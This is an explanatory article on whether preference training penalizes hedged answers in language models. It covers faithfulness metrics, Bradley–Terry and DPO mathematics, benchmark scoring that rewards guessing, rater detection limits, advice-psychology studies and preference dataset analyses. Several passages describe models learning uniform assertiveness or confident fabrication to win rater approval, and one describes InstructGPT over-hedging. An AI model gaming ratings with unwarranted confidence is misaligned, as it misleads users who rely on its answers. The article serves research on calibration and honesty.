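# Confidence-matched answers and preference-trained helpfulness: whether hedging is penalized, and what it costs

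## Confidence-matched answers and preference training

When a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude answers a factual question, its wording conveys a degree of certainty. Developers shape this wording partly through preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they pick. If those people mark down answers that sound unsure, the training could push a model to sound sure about everything, including what it gets wrong. Researchers have studied whether this happens and what a developer gives up by resisting it.

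### One question, four answers

A model asked for the capital of Mauritania could give a plain answer, "It's Nouakchott," which has no marker of certainty or doubt, though readers tend to take it as confident. It could add a hedge, a phrase that signals doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott." It could instead add a booster, a phrase that signals certainty, as in "I'm certain it's Nouakchott." Some papers call hedges weakeners and boosters strengtheners. The model could also abstain by saying "I don't know."

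The three replies that name the city are either all right or all wrong, but they differ in how much they encourage the reader to rely on the claim. A hedge suggests checking it, while a booster expresses a stronger commitment to it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, notes that a speaker who commits more strongly faces more scrutiny if the claim turns out false. Hedges are also imprecise. In studies the survey cites, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. An abstention gives the reader information about the model but none about Mauritania. It differs from a refusal on safety grounds, where the model may well have the answer.

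### How sure the model is

The best fit among the four replies depends on the model's internal confidence, which is its probability of being right as inferred from its own signals. One way to estimate this is to ask the model the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in its output left on, and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers are Nouakchott and two are Nouadhibou, the estimated confidence in Nouakchott is 0.8.

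Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled 20 extra answers per question and measured the model's confidence in its original answer as one minus the share of extra answers that contradicted it. Answers can differ without contradicting each other ("August 4, 1961" does not contradict "1961"), so they used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers, to identify contradictions. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

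*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) lists two ways to estimate a model's confidence that take less computation than repeated sampling. One is to read the probabilities the model assigns to each word or word fragment, but commercial providers usually hide these. The other is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which is not how people normally talk to a chatbot. Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation needed for each question.

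Internal confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy on average, so that about 60% of answers held at 0.6 confidence are right. Matching tone to internal confidence is a separate and more modest aim. A model that achieves it can still state a wrong answer confidently, but only when its samples agree, for example when it gives the same wrong city ten times out of ten.

### Matching the tone to the confidence

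In a confidence-matched style, a model varies its wording, length and tone with its internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers sound tentative. The opposite is uniform assertiveness, in which the model sounds just as confident on questions it can't answer correctly as on those it can. Ulmer and colleagues recount a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

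A developer can match an answer to the model's confidence by hedging, changing the answer's length or abstaining. Hedging is the most flexible, since it comes in degrees and leaves the answer in place. Abstention is all or nothing, and it can discard many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, consider a batch of answers that a calibrated model gives with 60% confidence. Abstaining on the whole batch avoids the 40% that are wrong but also loses the 60% that are right. They also simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstention alone meant discarding 52% of its correct answers.

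The proposal is to keep the answers but hedge them, and to call only confident errors "hallucinations". Part of the gain comes from changing the definition, since a reader who gets a hedged error still gets a wrong answer. The rest depends on readers responding sensibly to the hedge.

Length is a less direct way to match an answer to the model's confidence. An unsure model can leave out details such as dates and population figures and keep only the claim it can best support. But hedges add words, so keeping an answer short can conflict with hedging it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing long answers in training removes this hedging, though the experiments did not measure that effect directly.

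The idea that tone should track internal confidence, claim by claim, got a formal definition in 2024 from Yona and colleagues, who called it faithful response uncertainty. They score each claim's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give it judging only from the wording, and then compute

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|,

averaged over the claims in the response. Suppose internal confidence is 0.5. A plain answer, with decisiveness near 1, scores about 0.5, and an answer worded as a coin flip scores about 1. If internal confidence is 1, the coin-flip wording drops to 0.5. So the measure punishes needless hedging as well as missing hedging.

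The study tested five models, from the GPT and Gemini families of the time, on two sets of factual questions. None of the models hedged when asked normally. When told to hedge if uncertain, most stayed below 0.6 on a version of the score that weights all confidence levels equally, and the best result was 0.70. A model that always gives plain answers would score 0.5, and one that sounded half-sure about everything would score 0.75, so a middling score does not prove that a model's hedging matches its confidence. The weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence in the best-scoring cases is more informative. The models hedged on answers they gave consistently and were decisive about answers they gave inconsistently.

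In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined whether models use hedges consistently but with different meanings from people, so that "perhaps" might stand for 90% confidence. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, and averaged each model's internal confidence over the sentences containing each hedge. The averages were close together and shifted from one dataset to another. Much of the apparent stability in the ranking of phrases came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation across datasets for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Even if models have their own meanings for hedges, those meanings are not much use to a reader.

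*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the 2024 measure to models that write out their reasoning before answering. It scores each reasoning step separately because confidence can rise or fall between steps.

### How preference training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides the template for the process. It describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. The researchers started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text, then trained it to imitate answers that people had written, and then applied preference training.

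In preference training, the model produces two or more answers to one prompt, and a rater, who may be a paid annotator or a user, picks the better one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how chat products sometimes show a user two replies and ask which is better, and how the public site Arena collects votes in the same way. The winning answer only has to be preferred to the other one, so both can be wrong. The pair records which answer won but not why, so if one of them contained a hedge, the hedge is rewarded or penalized along with the rest of the text.

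The developer then trains a reward model on these pairs. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives the plain "It's Nouakchott" a reward of 1.2 and the hedged version 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will pick the plain answer about 69% of the time. If the rewards were equal, it would predict 50%. As Lambert points out, the prediction depends only on the difference, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%.

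Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picked the plain answer and 1.17 if the rater picked the hedged one, so a choice the model rated improbable changes the rewards more than one it rated probable. The fit is never very close, partly because raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose ratings were not in the training data.

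In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, in the ideal case, the trained model's probability for each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

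Under that formula, training can amplify a mild preference for plain answers. Suppose raters pick the plain answer over the hedged one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41, and the starting model gives the two answers equally often. With β at 1, the trained model gives the plain answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds of a plain answer become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so fewer than 2% of answers are hedged. Real training runs do not reach this ideal endpoint, but a slight preference among raters can still make the model almost uniformly assertive, even if no rater wanted that.

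Preference training can also make a model hedge too much, as InstructGPT sometimes did. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. The method amplifies whatever the raters reward, and nothing in it inherently favours assertive answers.

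Many developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the endpoint formula to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. DPO still fits a reward implicitly, as Lambert stresses, so a bias against hedging in the pairs also reaches the model through DPO.

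### What "penalized" can mean

The claim that hedging is penalized can mean that people rate hedged answers lower, that a reward model scores them lower, or that people use the product less. The hedge penalty is the drop when the same content comes with a hedge. It can be measured in ratings, reward-model scores, and win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that an answer or a model wins. Effects on use are harder to measure, and a penalty of one kind does not guarantee the others. A reward model can exaggerate a preference that raters barely have. Paid raters usually did not ask the question themselves, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge about their own data, and they do not face the consequences of relying on the answer. A user might find hedges irritating but keep using the product because its unhedged answers turn out to be reliable.

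It also matters which hedges draw the penalty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out the order that an unbiased reward model should follow, provided it is capable of judging the task:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect).

Under this judge, a hedge may lower the score of a correct answer and should raise the score of a wrong one. If a hedge loses 0.2 points when the answer is right and gains 0.6 when it is wrong, hedging raises the average score whenever the chance of being right is below 75%. A model with a confidence-matched style would gain points overall, because it would save its hedges for those questions. If hedges lose points on wrong answers too, hedging lowers the average score at every level of confidence, including on the uncertain questions the style is meant for.

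An average over all questions can hide the difference. Suppose the judge in the example scores a model that is right 90% of the time. Adding a hedge to every answer changes the average score by 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.6, or −0.12, which looks like a bias against hedging. On questions where the model is right only 40% of the time, adding a hedge raises the same judge's average score by 0.28.

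## Why raters and scoring rules might favour the assertive answer

A penalty for hedging could come from the rules developers use to score models, from raters who can't tell which answers are wrong, or from a habit of treating a confident adviser as knowledgeable. These are all reasons to expect a penalty before looking at any data on chatbots, but each has limits.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

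Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns an average score of p, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that whatever a model believes about the right answer, some answer has a better chance of earning the point than abstaining, which has none. The proof assumes a finite list of plausible answers, at least one of which would earn the point. The chances of earning the point, added up over the list, must then come to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero.

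OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, uses the example of a model asked for an unknown birthday. A guess of "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 10 points and make about 3,640 errors. A model that always abstains would make no errors but score lower.

The incentive changes if errors cost points. With a penalty of k points for a wrong answer, guessing earns

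p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 point puts the threshold at 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. With k = 3, an answer held at 80% confidence earns 0.2 points on average, while one held at 70% loses 0.2. Partial credit for abstaining works the same way. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

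Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. Examiners tell students about the penalty, but tests of language models have mostly applied it without mentioning it in the question, so a model has no information about how cautious to be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, proposed stating a confidence threshold in each question. The best policy on every test is then to answer if the chance of being right is above the stated threshold and otherwise abstain. They call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence number.

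The 2026 version includes an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers added a simple safeguard against confident errors to four models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table shows average scores when the questions didn't mention any penalty.

| Model | No penalty, without safeguard | No penalty, with safeguard | 1-point penalty, without safeguard | 1-point penalty, with safeguard |
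|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but one who subtracted a point per error would adopt it for all four. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty from 0 to 9. The gain at a penalty of 0 has little to do with abstention, because the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough without the safeguard. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without it, so they would have done better by never answering.

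Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The exception was WildBench, in which LLM judges score replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented content. This is an inference from the rubric, and the researchers did not measure how judges apply it.

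Benchmarks can shape a model even if nobody trains on them directly, because developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. OpenAI found a conflict between accuracy and caution when it compared two of its own models. Training rewards can also favour assertive answers, but developers can change them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, and added a reward for "I don't know." It reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

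### Why the derivation does not cover hedges

This argument about abstention doesn't carry over to hedges. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" earns the point if the grader checks only the city. Binary scoring of this kind rewards a model for answering every question, but hedging those answers doesn't change its score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (correct, incorrect and abstain) leave out phrases such as "I would guess."

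The rule does discourage leaving out doubtful details, which is one part of a confidence-matched style. If the expected answer is a date, "sometime in autumn" earns nothing, even if it is true and the model can't support anything more precise.

A penalty for errors doesn't reward hedging either, since a hedged error costs as much as a plain one. For hedging to pay, the score has to depend on the wording. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, shows how that could work. Let c be the confidence that an answer's wording conveys. The loss is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the average loss is

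p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is lowest when c = p. At 60% confidence, a plain answer with c = 1 has an average loss of 0.40, and an answer worded as 60% likely has a loss of 0.24. An answer worded as only 30% likely has a loss of 0.33, so hedging too much also costs points. The difficulty is in getting from words to c, given how differently people understand a word like "possible."

Raters have no answer key and don't award points by formula, so the benchmark argument doesn't automatically apply to them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that benchmarks penalize abstention and that reward models do too, because annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. It cites an earlier paper for that preference and doesn't measure it independently.

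OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A fully informed rater who follows that ranking prefers a guess to "I don't know" only when the guess is correct, so a model does better by guessing only when it is more than 50% confident. A 1-point penalty for wrong answers sets the same threshold. If the rater prefers any attempt to none, the guess always wins, as it does on a binary benchmark.

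An experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, suggests that many people are closer to the second rater. In the experiment, 599 participants went through 18 questions with an AI system and evaluated its responses, which included correct answers, false ones and, for most participants, statements that the system was unable to answer. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, then the false ones, then the abstentions, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They rated single responses to questions the researchers had chosen, so their ratings may not match what people would pick in a direct comparison or when they need the answer.

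### Raters who cannot check

Raters who want accurate answers can still reward assertive ones if they miss most errors. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a rater takes off h points for a hedge, because it makes the answer a little longer or less pleasant to read. The rater notices a wrong answer with probability d. A noticed error costs 3 points in a plain answer but only 1 point in a hedged one, since the hedge gave fair warning. The hedge therefore softens the loss by s = 2 points. If p is the model's chance of being right, hedging raises the average rating only if

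(1 − p) · d · s > h.

With h = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the condition becomes d > 0.3, so hedging is the better choice only if raters catch more than 30% of errors. Rearranging the same inequality shows that hedging is the better choice when confidence is below 1 − h/(d · s).

| Share of errors the rater notices | Hedging pays when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% |
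| 20% | 25% |
| 15% or less | never |

If the rater notices 15% of errors or fewer, a model that maximizes its ratings should sound sure about everything, including its wildest guesses. The rater cares about accuracy and takes off ten times as much for a plainly stated error as for a hedge, but it notices too few errors for that penalty to make hedging worthwhile.

A reward model trained on such ratings would also show the effect. When raters notice every error, a hedge on a wrong answer gains 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 points. When they notice 10% of errors, it gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, for a net loss of 0.1. Wrong answers would then score higher without a hedge, which violates the order that Fein and colleagues set out for an unbiased reward model. A small dislike of hedges is enough to cause this, even in raters who reward hedges on the errors they notice.

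A single figure for d can hide the problem, because the questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for the rater. Suppose raters catch 80% of errors on easy questions, where the model is 90% sure, and 10% on obscure ones, where it is 30% sure. A hedge saves 0.16 points on the easy questions and 0.14 on the obscure ones. Both are less than the 0.3-point penalty for hedging, so the plain answer scores higher on both. If raters caught 45% of errors everywhere, which is the average of the two rates, a hedge on the obscure questions would save 0.63 points, more than twice the penalty.

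Hedges might also prompt raters to check answers and find errors they would have missed under a confident tone. That would be good for users, but it could reduce the reward for hedging in training. Suppose raters notice 30% of errors in plain answers and 60% in hedged ones. With a penalty of 3 points for a noticed plain error and 1 point for a noticed hedged error, the average loss per error is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points for plain answers and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for hedged ones. At 50% confidence, hedging therefore saves only 0.15 points per answer, half the penalty for hedging.

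### What a rater can infer from tone

Raters may impose the penalty h even if they don't dislike hedging. A rater who sees the text but not the facts has to estimate whether the answer is right, and tone may be useful evidence. Suppose that, before preference training, a model's plain answers are right 80% of the time and its hedged answers 50%. A rater who knows this and scores each answer by its chance of being right would give 0.8 to plain answers and 0.5 to hedged ones, a difference of 0.3 that is reasonable given the information available.

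Training on those scores can destroy the information, because the model can raise its score by dropping its hedges without getting any more answers right. If half its answers were originally plain and half hedged, and it now gives only plain ones, 65% of them are right, so a rater who still scores them at 0.8 is overrating them. The rater also can't reward honesty by judging text alone, because a model that knows the answer and one that is guessing can give the same plain answer, word for word.

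This reasoning applies only when the two answers make different claims, which matters for experiments. If they name different cities, preferring the one without a hedge can be sensible. If they name the same city and only one is hedged, a rater comparing them side by side has no reason to think the unhedged one is more accurate. A penalty for the hedge would then have to come from something else, such as dislike of the wording, the extra length, or a habit of trusting confident speakers.

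Developers can weaken the effect by giving raters reference answers, search tools or more time, or by using raters with relevant expertise. Errors are also easy to spot in some tasks, as when a user runs a piece of code and it crashes. A user who votes seconds after reading a historical claim has much less chance to find out whether it is wrong.

### The argument of "The Polite Liar"

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a philosophical version of the case, using Harry Frankfurt's distinction in *On Bullshit* between liars and bullshitters. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to conceal it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it and cares only about the impression made. DeVilling argues that preference training produces bullshitting because raters reward answers that seem reliable. On this view, a model learns to sound confident without any intention to deceive, since the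 indifference to truth comes from the reward.

The argument is strongest where it distinguishes calibration from what DeVilling calls humility, which is close to matching tone to internal confidence. If a perfectly calibrated model words all its 70%-confidence answers as "The answer is X," a user who relies on them will be wrong 30% of the time. Calibration helps that user only if it changes the wording.

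Truth has some effect on the reward because raters notice some errors, so d in the model above is not 0. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which preference training reduced false claims, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Those may well be errors that raters can recognize. If so, training would remove the recognizable errors and leave the obscure ones. That is better than a reward unaffected by truth, but it would still do little to encourage hedging where the model's knowledge is weakest.

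DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and presents no new data. To support the claim that raters consistently prefer assertive answers to hedged ones, the paper cites a 2020 study of training models to summarize text, a task quite different from answering factual questions. DeVilling explains how a penalty for hedging could lead to confident fabrication, but has to assume that the penalty exists.

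DeVilling also proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on raters catching errors: penalize overconfident wording even when the answer turns out to be right. Overconfidence would be measured as the ratio of an answer's assertiveness to the evidence supporting it. A ratio near 1 would mean they match, and a much higher ratio would indicate overclaiming. The penalty would remove the reward for lucky guesses, but someone would still have to measure the evidence behind each claim, which DeVilling acknowledges is an open engineering problem.

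### Research on human advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and gave moderate estimates, while the other was overconfident and gave extreme ones. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three.

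In the second and third experiments, confidence affected how knowledgeable the advisers seemed. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls students thought each had made. An adviser who gives a stock a 70% chance of rising and one who gives it 95% have made the same call, so the higher number shouldn't count as an extra success. Price and Stone attribute the results to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

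The heuristic predicts that people will credit a uniformly assertive chatbot with knowledge it doesn't have. A human adviser might lose that credit after a conspicuous mistake, but only if someone discovers it. If users rarely find a chatbot's errors, it gains trust by sounding sure and seldom loses any for being wrong.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, complicate this picture. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, they separated advice that describes an uncertain event from an adviser who seems unsure. The phrase "I'm not sure, but" combines the two. An adviser who says confidently that a team has a 57% chance of winning gives uncertain advice without sounding hesitant.

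The economics blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes the designs and results at length. In the first six studies, participants recruited online predicted basketball or baseball games on the day they were played. They received advice based on well-calibrated betting markets, with each piece of advice coming from a different person, and earned more money for correct predictions. The researchers varied the certainty of the advice and, in all but one study, the confidence of the adviser separately. The effects depended heavily on the wording:

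| Wording | Rating of the advice |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but…" | Worse than when the adviser spoke confidently |
| "I am very confident that…" | Better than without the phrase |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Better than "The Chicago Cubs will win" |
| "There is about a 57% chance…" | Better than the certain version |
| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same as the certain version |
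| "The [team] will probably win" | Worse than the certain version |

Participants also followed uncertain advice about as often as certain advice. In the last two studies, they chose between two advisers. When one gave a certain prediction and the other an approximate chance, most participants chose the one who gave the chance. The share choosing the second adviser was 82.4% when that adviser gave the chance, but only 16.2% when that adviser claimed certainty.

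These results are relevant to raters who can't check an answer. People were judging predictions about games that hadn't happened yet, so nobody could know which advice was wrong, and uncertain advice still did well. In the earlier model, the right wording can bring h down to zero or below. Hedging then helps even if raters catch very few errors. The findings predict a penalty for a chatbot that says "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott," and perhaps none for one that gives a probability in a confident voice.

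Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of the research, describes "probably" as the one exception among the uncertain wordings, yet it is also one of the most natural ways for a chatbot to hedge. If a developer replaced "I'm not sure" with "probably", the answer might still be penalized. Numbers might avoid the penalty but sound strange, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

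Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested confidence intervals, which give a range around a numerical estimate. Participants chose between an adviser's forecast and their own. In all but one of the studies they describe, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. That suggests a chatbot could safely give a range for a population figure or a delivery time, but the finding is less useful for answers that aren't numbers, such as the name of a capital.

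The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Price and Stone found that people preferred extreme probabilities to moderate ones. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared probabilities with flat predictions, and found that people were happy with the probabilities. In a laboratory study, they also found that uncertain advice did better against certain advice when it stated a higher probability. People may therefore accept probabilities but still prefer high ones, in which case a chatbot would gain the least from stating its confidence when that confidence is lowest.

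Sports forecasts may also favour advisers who express uncertainty, because everyone knows that a baseball game could go either way and a flat prediction looks like an overclaim. But someone could look up a capital city, so doubt about it suggests that the adviser hasn't done so. Rude (2023), in slides for a conference talk, proposes that this difference could reconcile the conflicting findings, with exact answers seeming more credible for knowable facts and ranges for chance events. If that is right, the results on sports advice apply more to asking a chatbot who will win an election than to asking it who won the last one.

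People also differ in how they judge confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain, which again suggests that doubt impresses people only when it seems appropriate.

In an experiment, Nahar and colleagues compared a system that never abstained with systems that abstained rarely or often. Participants did not rate the abstaining systems' remaining answers as any more accurate, although users could reasonably place more trust in a chatbot's other answers if it says when it doesn't know. Nahar and colleagues also cite research on a related idea, in which human advisers sometimes seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next.

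## What preference datasets show about hedged and short answers

AI companies and academic groups have published many of their raters' comparisons, so other researchers can check whether hedged answers tended to lose. Unlike experiments that deliberately vary tone, these datasets contain only hedges that occurred naturally, and the two answers in a comparison can differ in other ways too. The data's advantage is that developers train models on choices like these.

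### Counting hedges and boosters

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four datasets used to train a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). Two came from OpenAI. One compares answers from WebGPT, a model that could search the web, and the other compares summaries. Anthropic's HH-RLHF compares chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, is synthetic, so its labels may not be human choices.

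The researchers had already compiled 105 hedges and 76 boosters from models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. They refined their search patterns over six rounds, until hand checks showed more than 90% accuracy. The patterns may be less accurate on summaries and chat, and the researchers warn that others may need to adapt them for different kinds of text.

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
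|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |

These figures imply that texts with a hedge won about 47% of the time, and texts with a booster about 48%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They preferred plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not towards certainty. But boosters lost to plain text by as much as hedges did, which could also mean that raters dislike any comment on how sure the writer is. The evidence for a specific dislike of doubt is the 8% gap between hedges and boosters.

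The three gaps are also hard to fit on one scale. Plain text beat boosted text by 9%, and boosted text beat hedged text by 8%, so plain text should beat hedged text by about 17%. The actual gap was only 9%. Each comparison uses a different set of prompts and answers, so other differences between the texts probably affect the results.

Even a gap this small could matter in training. If the hedge alone explains why hedged texts won 47% of the time, then under the idealized formula that Rafailov and colleagues derived, with β at 0.1, a model that started out hedging half its answers would still hedge about 24% of them after training.

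### Hedging at equal length

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a method that, unlike a phrase search, doesn't need a list of phrases chosen in advance. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on those differences. This small neural network describes each difference in terms of a few features. It had 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active for a typical pair.

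The features start out as unlabelled numbers. To interpret each one, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked for a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions whose labels correlated with the feature. Finally, they estimated how each feature related to the raters' choices, holding the difference in word count constant.

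They report the result as a change in win rate, which is how often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus how often it wins when it has less. A change of −14 points therefore means winning roughly 43% of the time instead of 57%. The table shows the features closest to hedging in six of the seven datasets they studied.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
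|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Uncertainty in place of an answer | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions in place of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Tentative wording in place of assertive wording | +3 | 12% |
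| Community Alignment | An answer that depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |

The most heavily penalized features mix doubt with a failure to answer. A single feature may cover both "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott," which expresses doubt but names the city, and "That's a difficult question, and it depends what you mean by a capital," which doesn't name one. The feature closest to measuring wording alone comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and there the tentative answers did slightly better. But on another feature in the same dataset, definitive answers gained 9 points over answers that hedged or refused.

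PRISM's raters were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects, such as abortion and religion, with a range of models. They penalized answers that asserted definitive opinions by 8 points and answers that wouldn't express any opinion on controversial topics by 14. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the model to engage with the question in a balanced way. A definitive opinion on a moral controversy can seem presumptuous, as can a definitive prediction about a baseball game, but raters may be less patient with a model that sounds unsure about a settled fact, such as the name of a capital city.

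The neutral result in Community Alignment has a similar limitation. Its raters compared answers to requests such as fashion and travel advice, where "it depends on your budget" is often the right thing to say. A model can express this kind of doubt about what the user wants while being confident of its facts. The Reddit result compares comments written by people, not chatbots, where the winner had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser.

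HH-RLHF may be the clearest case of how mixed evidence could produce a real penalty for honest hedges. Its raters presumably meant to teach models to give a helpful answer where possible. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could instead learn to avoid any uncertainty, since the raters' choices fit both lessons. But their features explained this dataset poorly, capturing only 30% of the improvement over chance that a reward model achieved in predicting the raters' choices, compared with 93% for Arena.

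The method has two further limits for questions like the one about Mauritania. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, although they kept ambiguous cases. They also computed the features from the answers alone, because adding the prompts didn't consistently improve predictions. A feature for doubt therefore can't distinguish a hedge on an obscure question from a hedge on an easy one.

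### The penalty for refusals on Arena

The largest effect Movva and colleagues found on Arena was a 31-point penalty for refusing a request. An answer that refused won roughly 35% of the time, against 65% when the other answer refused. Most of this penalty seems to concern refusals other than "I don't know", so it isn't strong evidence that users punish a model for admitting ignorance. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had declined a toxic request, often for sexual or violent content, and the other had complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

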